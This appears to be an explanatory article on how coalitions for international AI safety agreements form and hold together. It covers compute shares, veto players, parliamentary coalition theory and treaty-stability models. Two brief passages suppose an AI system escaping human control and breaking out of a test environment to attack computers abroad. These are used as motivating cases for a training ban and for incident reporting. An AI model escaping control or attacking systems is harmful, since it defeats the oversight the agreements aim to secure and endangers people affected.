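# Coalition formation and exclusion in international AI safety agreements

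## Who could join an AI safety agreement, and how its success is judged

In an international AI safety agreement, states or companies jointly commit to restrict, test or disclose some of their work on advanced artificial intelligence to make serious harm less likely. The members form a coalition, even if the agreement is not legally binding, and relevant non-members are called outsiders. Research on coalition formation examines which groups can reach and keep an agreement, and what happens when a major actor is missing.

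In late 2026 the United States and China lead in frontier AI, the most capable systems at a given time, and a handful of companies build it. No binding international agreement limits how capable they may make it. The two governments have agreed on little beyond a channel for AI incidents and a statement about military AI. Any global approach depends on both countries, according to ABC News' *A global AI safety strategy depends on US-China cooperation* (2026), and each regards the other as the problem. Samm Sacks, a China specialist at Johns Hopkins University, said that a formal agreement might be close to impossible, but that even acknowledging a shared risk would have some value.

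### The actors and their computing power

The usual measure of who matters is compute, meaning the chips, data centres and electricity that developers use to train and run AI systems. It is scarce and physical, and outsiders can roughly count it, as the research organisation Epoch AI does from customs records. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates that 72% of the AI compute added worldwide since 2022 has ended up in the United States. Citing the same research, 何 (2026), in *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距*, reported that the American share of new compute rose to 78% in the first half of 2026. A coalition without the United States would therefore leave out most of the world's frontier computing.

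China is a distant second, with about 10% of the compute added since 2022. It has about 18% of the chips, but they are weaker. China's share depends heavily on what is counted. Chinese companies owned just over 5% of the world total at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer*, but that excludes chips smuggled past American export controls. Epoch AI puts the smuggled stock between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents, a unit based on Nvidia's H100 chip. The middle estimate, 660,000, would be about a third of China's total compute.

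China is also closer to the frontier than one would expect from its compute. In Freedom Frequency's *America and China*, the analyst Dan Wang says the United States has roughly seven times China's compute but leads in models by only six to nine months. That short lag is a better reason than compute to consider China a veto player, an actor without which no effective coalition can form, at least for agreements meant to hold back the frontier.

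The European Union and the United Kingdom would bring little compute to an agreement. MUFG's *Relative AI Computational Power* (2026), a bank's chart based partly on Epoch AI's data, puts the EU's share of AI computing power below 5%. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) found that Britain had become marginal despite its history in supercomputing. All of Europe's major publicly reported AI data centres together appear to hold less computing power than one American cluster, the Amazon and Anthropic site in Indiana, according to *The Compute Coalition* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026). But the EU has a large market and can set conditions for selling into it. Its AI Act already places obligations on developers of the most capable general-purpose models.

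A few suppliers have leverage that shares of compute don't measure. The Taiwanese company TSMC fabricates almost every leading AI chip, and Nvidia, an American designer, accounts for over 60% of the world's AI compute, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026). The Dutch firm ASML is the only commercial supplier of the extreme-ultraviolet machines that print the finest circuits. A coalition can slow an outsider's access to new chips if these firms and their governments join, but probably can't without them. However, a government does not automatically control a firm that has its headquarters or production in the country. *AI supply chain country report* (Liu and Turobov, 2026) counts these two links separately. Swiss companies occupy nine positions in the AI supply chain and Swiss territory hosts one, while Vietnam has one position through its own firms and four on its territory.

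The Gulf states matter mostly because they may become major sites for data centres. Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy rank the United Arab Emirates alongside the United States as the most competitive places to build one, largely because big projects there come online quickly, though a war that delayed projects in the Emirates by eighteen months would push the country down to fourth. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast* projects that by 2031 China will own about 15% of world compute, Europe about 5%, and all other countries outside the United States about 11%. If that is right, a pact between the United States, China and Europe would cover nearly nine-tenths of the total, but it would leave out fast-growing sites where a company that disliked the rules might move its work.

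An agreement among AI companies would have to include cloud owners as well as the leading developers, unless governments regulated the cloud owners. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together hold 71% of the world's AI compute, up from 63% in early 2024, according to Epoch AI. This group only partly overlaps with the companies that build frontier models, and OpenAI and Anthropic mostly rent their compute. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) tentatively estimates that OpenAI used only 10% to 15% of operational compute at the end of 2025, and that the five developers with the most compute (OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and the laboratories inside Google and Meta) probably used less than half between them. A pledge among the leading developers would therefore probably leave more than half of the world's AI compute in other hands, and a newcomer with enough money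 could rent some of it.

### Excluded, unwilling, or a member in name only

An actor may be outside an agreement because the members exclude it or because it is a holdout, meaning that it could join but declines. Members would admit a holdout that offered to accept the whole commitment, but would still turn away an excluded actor that did so. The distinction matters because members can end an exclusion by changing their minds, whereas a holdout will join only if the terms improve or staying out becomes worse for it.

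Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy propose a coalition of democracies to build AI infrastructure together. China would be an excluded actor because it could not join whatever it promised about safety. The United States would be a holdout if it refused to join a pact open to it on the ground that the pact would help China, which is the reason President Trump has given for resisting regulation.

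A country can be both a holdout and excluded. In September 2026 Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, called for a slowdown in AI development. He wrote that pacing the technology globally would require China's cooperation, but also that the United States should keep its restrictions on selling China advanced chips. ABC News reported that China's foreign ministry responded by complaining of fearmongering and confrontation, and that a state newspaper called the essay a "Cold War playbook". If China refused an agreement on such terms, the United States would call it a holdout, China would say it had been shut out, and both would be partly right.

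A member that joins and then breaks the commitment poses a different problem, because it still counts towards the membership and the others may be less watchful because it signed. But it may also have accepted inspections or reporting duties that no outsider has, which gives the others some chance of catching it. That chance depends on verification, the means by which members check on one another. The smuggling estimates are discouraging, since the upper figure is more than five times the lower one. Those chips were smuggled in breach of export controls rather than a treaty, but inspectors looking for a hidden training site would have to do much the same counting.

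### Stability, inclusiveness and effectiveness

A coalition is stable if its members stay in and comply with the agreement. The definition includes compliance because a state can remain a member for decades while ignoring what it signed.

Inclusiveness measures which countries have joined, weighted by their capability. A simple version adds up the members' shares of world compute. Using Epoch AI's shares of compute added since 2022, a coalition of just the United States and China would score about 82%, and a coalition of every other country would score about 18%. Counting signatures instead would make the first coalition look tiny and the second nearly universal. But compute is only a rough weight. It undervalues China, whose models are closer to the frontier than its share of chips would suggest, and it gives almost no weight to the Netherlands, home of the chip-equipment maker ASML. A data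 centre's location also doesn't show who uses its compute, because customers abroad can use it remotely.

An agreement is effective if it makes the risk of serious harm lower than it would otherwise have been. This is the most important measure of success and the hardest to observe, because nobody can see what would have happened without the agreement. It has to account for how outsiders respond. If members slow down and an excluded rival speeds up, the risk from the members falls but the risk from the rival grows, so total risk could rise or fall.

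An agreement can succeed on one of these three measures and fail on another. In November 2026 Trump and the Chinese leader Xi Jinping agreed that humans should stay in charge of major military decisions involving AI, but neither side explained how this would work, as Udinmwen (2026) pointed out in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*. The understanding is about as inclusive as a two-party deal can be, because it includes both leading powers. It may well last, because they have to do little to keep it. But without a mechanism, there is no way to tell whether it changes what either army does.

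### Free riding

Free riding means benefiting from others' restraint without sharing the burden. It arises because safety from a global catastrophe is what economists call a public good, meaning that no country can be excluded from the benefit and one country's benefit leaves no less for the rest. In *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good*, Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues apply the idea to AI developers. The company or state that takes safety measures bears the burden of them while everyone benefits, so each has reason to do less than would be best for all.

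A small example shows how strong the incentive to free-ride is. Suppose each of ten equal developers can give up 3 units of profit or power to restrain itself, which lowers the common risk by an amount worth 1 unit to each of them. If all ten restrain themselves, each gains 10 and gives up 3, for a net gain of 7. If one developer doesn't restrain itself, it still gains 9 from the others and gives up nothing. Whatever the others do, a developer gains only 1 unit from its own restraint and gives up 3, so each one acting alone prefers not to restrain itself, and all ten end up with 0 instead of 7.

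The temptation to free-ride is probably stronger in AI than this suggests. A country that lets others slow their AI development benefits from the lower risk, just as it would benefit from their carbon cuts, but it also improves its competitive position relative to them. Trump has repeatedly declared that the nation that leads in AI "wins".

A large enough state may gain more from its own restraint than it loses, in which case it will hold back whatever the others do. Blomquist and colleagues call such a state a "privileged group", a term from the economist Mancur Olson. In *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, Parrack (2026) argues in effect that the United States would lose little by holding back. By Parrack's figures, it has about nine times China's AI compute, and a few months' delay in research would not erase that advantage. However, this argument addresses only the loss from restraint,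 and it depends on export controls continuing to work. Blomquist and colleagues add that great powers deciding separately may still set off a race.

### Why the kind of commitment decides how much an outsider matters

The ten developers above made contributions that add up, as do contributions to shared safety research. If one laboratory publishes a better test for whether a model could help someone build a biological weapon, every other laboratory can use it, and a second test from another laboratory adds to the first. If a developer stays out, the coalition loses only what that developer would have contributed, so a coalition for shared research can start small. However, some safety work also makes models more capable, which Blomquist and colleagues call safety-capability entanglement, and members may not want to share that work with a rival.

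If a single training run could produce a system that escapes human control, the restraint of nine developers would not make up for the recklessness of a tenth. The protection offered by a ban on dangerous training therefore depends more on the least careful actor able to carry out such a run, whether or not it has joined the agreement, than on the combined restraint of all the actors.

That set may be large. Several governments are converging on a threshold of roughly 10²⁶ to 10²⁷ training operations, above which a system deserves special scrutiny, according to GCSP's *The U.S. And China Agree On Almost Nothing Except AI's Deadliest Risks* (2026), an opinion piece. An H100 chip performs about 10¹⁵ operations a second at its peak. At 40% of that rate, some 29,000 chips could reach the lower threshold in a hundred days. Chipmakers had sold the equivalent of about 20 million H100s by the end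 of 2025, so an outsider would need around 0.15% of the total to reach the lower threshold, or 1.5% to reach the higher one. A coalition with 99% of the world's compute could still fail to enforce a ban set at the lower threshold.

This hardest case probably overstates the trouble, because a system that passes a threshold for scrutiny is not necessarily dangerous. If the danger begins only at capabilities that nobody has yet reached, a ban among the leaders would delay it until the most capable outsider could reach them. That delay might be the six to nine months by which Chinese laboratories trail, or perhaps longer if they depend on copying American advances. For a pause, an agreed halt to making frontier AI more capable, whether that outsider joins matters far more than whether the next fifty states do.

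Incident reporting requires much less of its members. If an AI system breaks out of its test environment and attacks computers in another country, a prompt warning helps that country whether or not anyone else belongs to the scheme. Any two parties can start one, as China and the United States did in September 2026 when they agreed to set up a channel for AI-related incidents (Wu, 2026, *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety*). A third member would add two more useful links, but if it refused to join, the first two could still warn each other. Domestic rules already provide some of the groundwork. California requires developers to report critical safety incidents, New York's law sets a deadline of about 72 hours, and Chinese frameworks also call for rapid reporting. Free riding is less of a problem here because members can share warnings only with those who share theirs, though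 a government may still hide an incident that embarrasses it or reveals a secret capability.

### Why parliaments serve as a comparison

States have seldom formed AI coalitions, and there is little record of what happens when they exclude another state. There is a much longer record of coalitions and exclusion in parliaments. In many European countries no party wins a majority, so parties must form coalitions to govern. In some of these countries, the other parties have agreed never to govern with a particular party, an arrangement known as a cordon sanitaire. Researchers know how many seats each party held, which partners it ruled out and how long the resulting government lasted, and they can follow the excluded party through later elections. The comparison is weaker because a coalition of states cannot bind outsiders the way a parliamentary majority can bind the parties that voted against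 it.

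## How parties choose coalition partners, and what barring one of them changes

In a hypothetical parliament of 100 seats, 51 votes are needed to decide. Party A has 34 seats, B and P have 22 each, C has 14 and D has 8, so no party can govern alone. Five coalitions are minimal winning, meaning that each has a majority and would lose it if any one member left. They are AB, AP and ACD with 56 seats each, BPC with 58, and BPD with 52. Political scientists have argued since the early 1960s about which sort of coalition parties prefer, and the main theories predict different coalitions even in a parliament this small.

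### Jobs, seats and neighbours

In *The Theory of Political Coalitions* (1962), the American political scientist William Riker assumed that politicians want above all to win. He argued for the size principle, which is that they build coalitions "just as large as they believe will ensure winning and no larger". The winners gain only what the losers lose, so adding a partner whose votes the coalition doesn't need means sharing the same gains with one more party. In the example, the size principle predicts BPD, the majority with the fewest seats, which leaves the largest party in opposition.

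The principle depends on strict conditions, which Damiani (2026) sets out in *Looking for a "Genuine Science of Politics"*, a study of Riker's use of game theory. The game must be zero-sum, so that one side's gain is the other's loss. The players must be rational, know everything relevant and be able to compensate one another for support. Real party leaders know less, and a leader who isn't sure of every vote may sensibly take on an extra partner.

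The sociologist William Gamson had reached a similar view in 1961 by asking how coalition partners divide what they win. He argued that each partner expects the others to demand "a share of the payoff proportional to the amount of resources" they bring. For a government, the resources are seats and the payoff is ministries. B would therefore get 39% of the ministries in a coalition with A (22 of 56 seats), but 42% in BPD (22 of 52). P and D also get their largest shares in BPD, so parties that expect proportional shares will tend to form the smallest majority.

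The sharing rule, now called Gamson's law, has a better record than the size principle. Browne and Franklin (1973) first tested it systematically in *Aspects of Coalition Payoffs in European Parliamentary Democracies*, using cabinets in thirteen countries. Half a century later, *Refining Gamson* introduces the law as one of the most robust regularities in political science but then challenges it. Bocconi University, which publicised the study's results, said the law "may be far less solid than previously thought".

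Neither Riker's principle nor Gamson's law depends on what the parties believe. Suppose that the parties stand in the order C, B, D, A, P from left to right. BPD now looks odd, because P would be governing with B and D while A, which stands between them and P, was in opposition. Robert Axelrod argued in 1970 that parties prefer partners next to them on the spectrum, since neighbours have less to disagree about. On that view the most likely government is AP, because A and P are neighbours and together have a majority. Abram de Swaan found some support for this idea in a comparative study published in 1973. Of 108 majority coalitions in nine countries, 85 had no ideological gap between their members.

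### How well the theories predict real governments

*Coalition formation theories revisited* (Chua and Felsenthal, 2006) tested which rules would have picked 65 governments from De Swaan's data, all formed directly after an election. The fewest-seats rule succeeded 26 times (40%), and a rule that chose the most compact group of neighbours succeeded 34 times (52%). Both did far better than chance, but the test was generous because it supplied the prime minister's party in advance and counted a success if the real government was among the coalitions that a rule allowed. Across 18 Israeli elections between 1949 and 2006, the fewest-seats rule never succeeded and the neighbours rule succeeded twice.

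*The Conditional Impact of Incumbency on Government Formation* (Martin and Stevenson, 2009) estimates how much each feature of a coalition changes its odds of forming. It covers 256 rounds of bargaining in Europe and compares the government that formed each time with every other combination of parties, 65,320 in all. Martin and Stevenson's 2001 study had found that a minimal winning coalition was about twice as likely to form as one with members to spare. The 2009 study, using new data, found it about three times as likely, after allowing for some parties being generally more likely to govern than others. Ten more points of left-right division within a coalition lowered its odds by between a fifth and a quarter.

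The 2001 study found, surprisingly, that incumbency mattered more than either. The outgoing coalition was about six times as likely to form as an otherwise similar alternative. In the later analysis it was two and a half times as likely, and its advantage depended on how it had ended. A government that had collapsed in a quarrel between its members was a tenth as likely to return as one that had ended peacefully.

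Even with all this information, researchers can't reliably predict which government will form. Bäck and Dumont's *Combining Large-n and Small-n Strategies* (2007) concluded that they could predict no more than about a third of Western European governments. Using size and ideology alone, they could predict 12%, and most of the improvement beyond that came from knowing who was already in office. The theories are more useful for ruling out unlikely governments than for predicting the one that will form.

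A coalition is much less likely to form when one of its members has publicly refused to govern with another. In Martin and Stevenson's replication of their 2001 model, such a coalition had about one-eighteenth the odds of a similar coalition without a refusal. The estimated effect became much larger when the model allowed for each party's general chances of governing, so it isn't just that unpopular parties seldom get into office. But parties may rule out only partners they would never have chosen anyway, for example because of a dislike specific to those two parties.

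### When everyone refuses P

Now suppose that all the other parties refuse to govern with P, as Belgium's parties did with the far-right Vlaams Blok. This rules out AP, BPC and BPD, and leaves AB and ACD as the only minimal winning coalitions. Both contain A, which has become a veto player because the other eligible parties have only 44 seats between them. The governments that the theories favoured, Riker's BPD and Axelrod's AP, are both among those ruled out.

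The Banzhaf index quantifies the change. Lionel Penrose proposed the underlying measure in 1946, and John Banzhaf reinvented it in 1965. The calculation starts with a list of every winning coalition, including those with more members than they need to win. Each party's count is the number of these coalitions that would lose their majority if that party left. Its index is that count divided by the total of all the parties' counts.

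With P eligible, there are sixteen winning coalitions, and A is decisive in ten of them. Of the other six, three don't include A and three would still win without it. The number of coalitions in which each party is decisive, added up over all five parties, is 26, so A's index is 10/26, or 38%. With P barred, there are five winning coalitions (AB, ABC, ABD, ABCD and ACD), and A is decisive in all of them. The total is now ten, so A's index is 5/10, or 50%.

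| Party | Seats | Times decisive, P eligible | Index | Times decisive, P barred | Index |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 34 | 10 | 38% | 5 | 50% |
| B | 22 | 6 | 23% | 3 | 30% |
| P | 22 | 6 | 23% | none | 0% |
| C | 14 | 2 | 8% | 1 | 10% |
| D | 8 | 2 | 8% | 1 | 10% |

C and D have the same index although C has nearly twice as many seats, because D can do everything with 8 seats that C can do with 14. Samoilova (2026), in a thesis on elections in 37 parliamentary democracies, describes this as the difference between numerical size and strategic necessity.

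A's rise from 38% to 50% is a little misleading, though, because removing P's share raised every remaining party's index by the same proportion. The Shapley-Shubik index shows the effect of the veto better. It measures how often a party's arrival creates a majority when the parties are lined up in every possible order. A's arrival does so in 48 of 120 orders (40%) when P is eligible and in 14 of 24 (58%) when P is barred, while B's index rises only from 23% to 25%. Chua and Felsenthal interpret the Banzhaf measure as the chance of casting a decisive vote and the Shapley-Shubik index as the share of the prize that a party can expect. On that interpretation, most of the share that P loses goes to A.

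These are measures of opportunity, and parties don't seem to use them to choose partners. The game theorist Robert Aumann suggested that the party forming a government chooses the coalition in which its own Shapley-Shubik index is highest. Chua and Felsenthal found that this rule correctly predicted 8 of the 65 governments, while picking at random would have predicted about 13.

Barring P guarantees A a place in government and strengthens its bargaining position, but forces it to work with parties it agrees with less. A loses P, its neighbour on the spectrum, as a partner. It must now govern with B, on the other side of D, or form a three-party government with D and with C, at the far end of the spectrum. If the partners insist on leaving no gap between them, the most compact government is ABD, which has 64 seats and includes D even though A and B have a majority without it. If the partners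 share ministries by Gamson's law, A gets 61% of them in AB or ACD, the same share it would have had with P.

If A is excluded instead, B and P benefit for the same reason. The remaining minimal winning coalitions are BPC and BPD, so B and P each hold a veto, even if they dislike each other.

### Who would hold a veto over an AI coalition

Applying this to AI requires defining a winning coalition. It could be one that controls enough compute, or enough of the chip supply, to limit what everyone else can do. Different parties hold vetoes under these two definitions.

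According to Epoch AI, the United States has 72% of the compute added since 2022, China has 10% and all other countries have 18%. If limiting the others took only a simple majority of this compute, the United States could do it alone. Suppose instead that it takes 80%, a figure chosen only for illustration. The United States then needs either China, for a total of 82%, or the rest of the world, for a total of 90%. If the rest of the world is treated as one bloc, the Banzhaf index gives the United States 60% of the voting power and the other two 20% each.

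If the members leave China out, the only winning coalition is the United States with the rest of the world. Each then holds a veto and has an index of 50%. Barring China therefore weakens the United States on this definition, whereas barring P had strengthened A. P belonged to every majority that could form without A, but China was an alternative partner that the United States could threaten to turn to. Excluding a large actor helps the largest remaining one only if the others could have used the excluded actor to form a majority without the largest remaining one. In practice the effect would be milder, because the rest of the world is not one bloc and the United States would need only 8 of the 18 points those countries hold.

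If the United States refuses to join, the other parties together have 28% of compute. They could not reach even a simple majority, so no winning coalition could form, and no party could hold a veto over one.

Chip supply is the more realistic version, since owning most of the world's compute does not by itself stop others from using theirs. A coalition that wanted to cut off new advanced chips would need the Netherlands for ASML's machines, Taiwan for TSMC's factories, and very probably the United States for Nvidia's designs. China has no veto, so excluding it doesn't stop the other three from acting, and it creates no new veto players because those three already hold vetoes. But any of the three could end the cutoff by leaving. Aumann made the same complaint about bare majorities in parliament, where any partner can bring down the government.

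If the United States refused, Taiwan and the Netherlands would still hold vetoes, and on paper they could cut off even American buyers. They seem very unlikely to do so, given how much Taiwan depends on American military support. A cut-off would also not affect the chips already running in American data centres. An American refusal therefore probably leaves no winning coalition on either definition, while a coalition without China can still control supply.

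However, controlling supply would not give the members control over China. China would still be a veto player for a pause even if it had no say over any machine or factory the members needed, because its laboratories have their own chips and are close behind the leaders.

### What parliaments have and AI lacks

Riker defines a coalition as a subgroup that "by the rules accepted by all members, can decide for the whole". In a parliament, a party that the others exclude loses its influence over the decision but still has to obey it, because it accepts those rules. A state excluded from an AI safety agreement also loses its influence, but it keeps its data centres and can go on using them as it likes. The parliamentary result therefore shows who gains bargaining power inside the coalition, but not whether the coalition will be able to restrain anyone outside it.

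Aumann thought that game theory predicts best in a "structured situation, with set rules", and gave the formation of Israeli governments as an example. Yet his own rule did not pick the right government after any of the 18 Israeli elections that Chua and Felsenthal checked. That is a reason to be modest about predicting AI coalitions, where there are no agreed rules and even the parties' weights, which in a parliament are known from seat counts, are uncertain. For example, nobody knows how many chips smugglers have brought into China.

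The prize in a parliament is also fixed, because there are only so many ministries. A party that joins the government takes some from the others, which is Riker's whole reason for keeping coalitions small. This size principle is wrong for a ban or a pause, because safety is a public good. A new member takes none away from the existing members, and usually adds some by restraining itself. According to Damiani, Martin Shubik, the game theorist who refereed Riker's manuscript for Yale University Press in 1961, thought that much of the analysis would survive without a zero-sum prize, because interests can clash in other kinds of game too. That seems right for a club that hands out something scarce, such as chips or places in shared data centres, since its members have good reason to turn away a partner they don't need.

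The effect of habit may carry over better to international agreements, since it doesn't depend on a majority rule or a fixed prize. Martin and Stevenson found that parties with a lot of recent experience governing together were about 40% more likely to form a coalition than parties with little. They suggest that partners learn what the other side can get its own people to accept. If governments learn the same way, the incident channel between the United States and China could make a larger agreement somewhat easier, even if it carries few warnings. But Europe's coalition parties had far more practice working together than these two governments have had on AI, and after a public quarrel, that experience made them less likely to form another coalition.

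## Why treaties attract few members, and what can enlarge them

No majority can vote a state into a treaty, and a member can usually withdraw by giving notice. A treaty therefore has to be self-enforcing, meaning that each member finds it worthwhile to stay even though no higher authority compels it to. Economists have studied what this requires since the early 1990s, mostly for pollution treaties, taking their central definitions from a study of price-fixing.

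### When a coalition is stable

d'Aspremont, Jacquemin and colleagues (1983), in *On the stability of collusive price leadership*, described an industry in which some firms form a cartel and hold back output to raise the price, while the rest sell as much as they like at that price. The outsiders always earn more than the members. The economist George Stigler had noticed the same thing about mergers in 1950, when he wrote that a promoter gets from other firms "almost every encouragement, in fact, except participation". It might seem to follow that every cartel falls apart. But when a firm leaves, the price drops, and the drop can cost the firm more than it gains by selling freely.

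A cartel is internally stable if no member would earn more by leaving, and externally stable if no outsider would earn more by joining. d'Aspremont and colleagues proved that with a finite number of identical firms, at least one cartel size always meets both conditions. In their worked example, that size is three, no matter how many more firms are in the industry. *Strategies for the International Protection of the Environment* (Carraro and Siniscalco, 1993) applied the same test to countries bargaining over pollution and found that stable coalitions exist but few countries join them.

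A small example with ten actors shows why. When an actor restrains itself, it loses 1, and every actor, including itself, gains 0.3. Treaty members do what is best for them jointly, while each outsider does what is best for itself. An outsider never restrains itself, because it would lose 1 to gain 0.3. Three members wouldn't either, since each would lose 1 and gain 0.9. Four members would, because each loses 1 and gains 1.2, a net gain of 0.2. The six outsiders each gain the full 1.2 because they don't restrain themselves.

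Only a coalition of four will both restrain itself and last. If one of the four leaves, the other three stop restraining themselves, and the leaver gets 0 instead of 0.2. If a fifth joins, it gets 0.5, but it would get 1.2 by leaving, because the other four would still restrain themselves. In *A Theory of International Cooperation* (1998), the economist Scott Barrett states that in this linear case, the stable size is the smallest whole number greater than the cost divided by the benefit. Here that ratio is 1/0.3, or about 3.33, so the stable size is four. It doesn't depend on the total number of actors and would still be four among a hundred.

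The rule doesn't determine which four actors join. Every actor would rather be one of the six outsiders, so each may wait for others to join.

### Why large coalitions achieve little

The table keeps the ten actors and the cost of 1, and changes only how much one actor's restraint benefits each of them.

| Benefit to each actor | Stable size | Total gain from that coalition | Total gain if all ten restrained themselves |
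|---|---|---|---|
| 0.11 | 10 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.15 | 7 | 3.5 | 5 |
| 0.3 | 4 | 8 | 20 |
| 0.6 | 2 | 10 | 50 |

When the benefit is 0.11, all ten actors join, but their combined gain is only 1 unit. When the benefit is 0.6, two actors gain enough from restraint to continue it without the others. A third actor can rely on them to continue, so it stays out, and the group misses 40 of the 50 units it could have gained.

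*Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements* (Barrett 1994) is best known for the result that large coalitions tend to be stable only when they achieve little. In an extreme case from the 1998 paper, 150 countries can sustain full cooperation if each gives up 149 to gain 150. By this reasoning, an AI safety statement that almost every government is happy to sign probably requires very little of them.

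How far the result applies to AI depends on its assumptions, one of which is that restraint is all or nothing. In a study published by the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization, ten modelled countries chose how much pollution to cut, and treaty members cut more as their number grew. The stable treaty had three members. A fourth country would have earned 5,600 units inside the treaty and 6,200 outside, and the three members achieved only about 12% of the gain from full cooperation. With other cost and benefit curves, the stable number of members ranged from none to all.

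The number of actors also matters, and may make cooperation easier on AI than on climate change. If only two actors matter and both gain from joint restraint, neither can free-ride, because when one leaves, the other stops restraining itself too. In Barrett's model, two countries can always cooperate, but three may be too many. An agreement would be close to this two-actor case if it covered only systems that the United States and China alone could build, but not if it covered systems that a dozen companies could train.

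Barrett's model also assumes that countries are identical. Finus and McGinty (2015) allowed them to differ in costs and benefits, and found that differences can help cooperation and even reverse Barrett's result. But some differences enlarge a coalition without making it more effective. *Formation of international environmental agreements and payoff allocation* (Grabisch, Parilina and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier work in which large coalitions lasted only if they included countries that contributed little. Adding states without advanced AI laboratories to a pause would similarly increase its membership but contribute little to its effect.

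The members in these examples meet only once, whereas states deal with each other for decades. In theory, patient players who meet repeatedly can sustain cooperation in a group of any size by threatening to stop cooperating forever if anyone cheats. Barrett argues that they wouldn't carry out this threat, because all of them would do better to forgive and start again. A more believable punishment is for the cheat to restrain itself for a while when the others don't, which gives each punisher 0.3. In a group of four, forgiving the cheat would give each of them only 0.2, so they punish. In a group of five, forgiving would give each of them 0.5, so they wouldn't punish, and the limit is again four.

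Barrett assumes that members keep their promises, but this assumption does not make the coalition any larger. A member that cheats can do no worse than act as though it had left, so a threat that deters it from leaving also deters it from cheating. However, this works only if the others can see what it is doing. Suppose one of the four members secretly trains a forbidden AI model while the other three continue to restrain themselves. The cheat gets 0.9, compared with 0.2 for complying and 0 for leaving openly. Where verification is poor, secret cheating is therefore more tempting than leaving, and these models do not account for it.

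### Making the treaty wait for members

A minimum participation rule keeps an agreement from taking effect until enough actors, or certain named ones, have joined. Suppose the treaty among the ten actors takes effect only if all ten ratify it. An actor that refuses can't benefit from the others' restraint, because the others won't restrain themselves without the treaty. Each actor gets 2 by joining (3 in benefits minus the cost of 1) and 0 by refusing, so it joins.

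But if one actor refuses anyway, the other nine would net 1.7 each by going ahead without it, and nothing by sticking to the rule. They would do better to waive the rule, and an actor that expects them to do so can stay out and collect 2.7. The rule deters free riding only if the remaining members really would give up, which in this example means a threshold of four, the size that was stable even without the rule. Barrett points out that most treaties end up with more members than their clause requires, which suggests that the clause mainly helps countries to coordinate, since each can ratify knowing that it won't have to act alone.

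The rule does not help with a holdout that is content to have no agreement, and it gives every actor it names a veto. If a pause took effect only once the United States and China had both joined, neither would have to pause alone, but either could block the pause by not joining.

### Paying reluctant states

The four members could instead pay others to join. A fifth member would net 0.5 inside the treaty and 1.2 outside, so it would lose 0.7 by joining. Its restraint is worth 0.3 to each of the four, or 1.2 in total, so they could pay it 0.7 and still gain 0.5. At 0.7 each, they could bring in all six outsiders for 4.2 and receive 7.2 in extra benefits.

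But the payers then have a reason to leave. With all ten in the agreement, each payer nets 0.95 after payments, but it would get 2.7 if it left and the other nine carried on. Carraro and Siniscalco (1997), in *International Environmental Agreements*, explain that such payments work only if the payers have committed themselves to cooperate, so the agreement is no longer fully self-enforcing. Barrett (1999), in *International Cooperation and the International Commons*, concludes that payments alone have virtually no effect on how much cooperation a self-enforcing agreement can sustain.

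Payments can still persuade a country to join when it would otherwise lose by joining, as they did for poorer countries under the ozone treaty, but the rich countries may then free-ride on one another's contributions. FAO calculated how many donors could keep up full payments for conserving wildlife in poorer countries. Up to 71 could do so when the total gain from cooperation among 20 donors was only 0.02, but no more than three could when that gain was 1,823.

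Disagreement over how to divide the gains can break up a coalition. In *Climate Clubs*, William Nordhaus (2015) gives the example of three regions sharing 300 units by majority vote. They start with 100 each, until two of them agree to take 110 each and leave the third with 80. The third can then offer one of them a better deal, and any new division can be overturned in the same way. Nordhaus calls this the "stab-in-the-back syndrome". *Incentives and Stability of International Climate Coalitions*, by Bosetti, Carraro and colleagues, used a detailed climate model and found that payments did not make a universal coalition stable, though some smaller coalitions could be stable with them.

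Access to advanced chips might be the most attractive incentive to join an AI agreement, but it would give a reluctant state the means to do what the agreement is meant to prevent. Money or trade concessions would avoid this problem, but a government that expects AI to determine which country leads the world may not accept anything the members would be willing to offer.

A coalition can also act as a club by offering benefits that outsiders don't get. Carraro and Siniscalco suggest linking a pollution treaty to joint research whose results stay mostly among the members. However, the members' technological edge shrinks as more countries share it, so at some point they may do better by turning applicants away. The countries outside the treaty would then include some that want to join, as well as free riders. A safety agreement that offered its members joint AI research could end up excluding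 states whose restraint it needs.

### Penalising outsiders

Nordhaus proposed a club that penalises outsiders. Members would agree on a minimum domestic price for carbon emissions, for example $25 a ton, and put a uniform percentage tariff on all imports from non-members. Nordhaus tested the idea in a model that divides the world into 15 regions. With no tariff, the only stable coalitions barely cut emissions. A low tariff of perhaps 2% brought high participation as long as the agreed carbon price was no more than about $50 a ton.

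With a 2% tariff, the United States would lose about $10 billion a year by being the only region outside. Its extra emissions would do about $16 billion of damage to other countries, so the penalty is roughly in line with the harm. Tariffs can also benefit the countries that impose them, because a large group of buyers can push down the price of its imports. Members would therefore have less reason to forgive an outsider than if punishing it hurt them too.

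In the ten-actor example, an outsider always loses 0.7 by joining, so a penalty of more than 0.7 brings everyone in. But the size of the penalty depends on how many members impose it. Suppose each member can impose a penalty of 0.1 on an outsider. Four members can impose only 0.4, so the club stays at four. Once eight have joined, they can impose 0.8, so the last two join and nobody then wants to leave. Barrett describes membership under sanctions as a coordination game, in which each country wants to join if enough others do. A club that starts small may therefore never grow, even if a large one would last.

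Rivalry increases the penalty needed to keep members in a coalition. Suppose an outsider also gains 0.1 in competitive advantage for each competitor that holds back. A member of the full coalition could then get 3.6 by leaving instead of 2 by staying, so the penalty for leaving would have to exceed 1.6 rather than 0.7. An outsider can overtake more rivals when the coalition is larger. Rivalry is therefore one reason to doubt that tariffs as mild as Nordhaus's would work for a pause in AI.

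Outsiders could also retaliate against the club's tariffs. Nordhaus wants countries to amend trade law to permit the tariffs and forbid retaliation, but the United States or China could ignore such a rule and seriously damage the members' economies. The club could much more easily bring in a medium-sized state that depends on trade with its members.

### Members who look ahead

In the standard models, a member considering leaving assumes that all the others will stay. At the opposite extreme, each member might expect any exit to dissolve the coalition. All ten actors would then stay, because each would get 2 by staying and 0 by leaving. But that expectation is hard to justify, since the remaining nine would still gain by keeping the coalition going.

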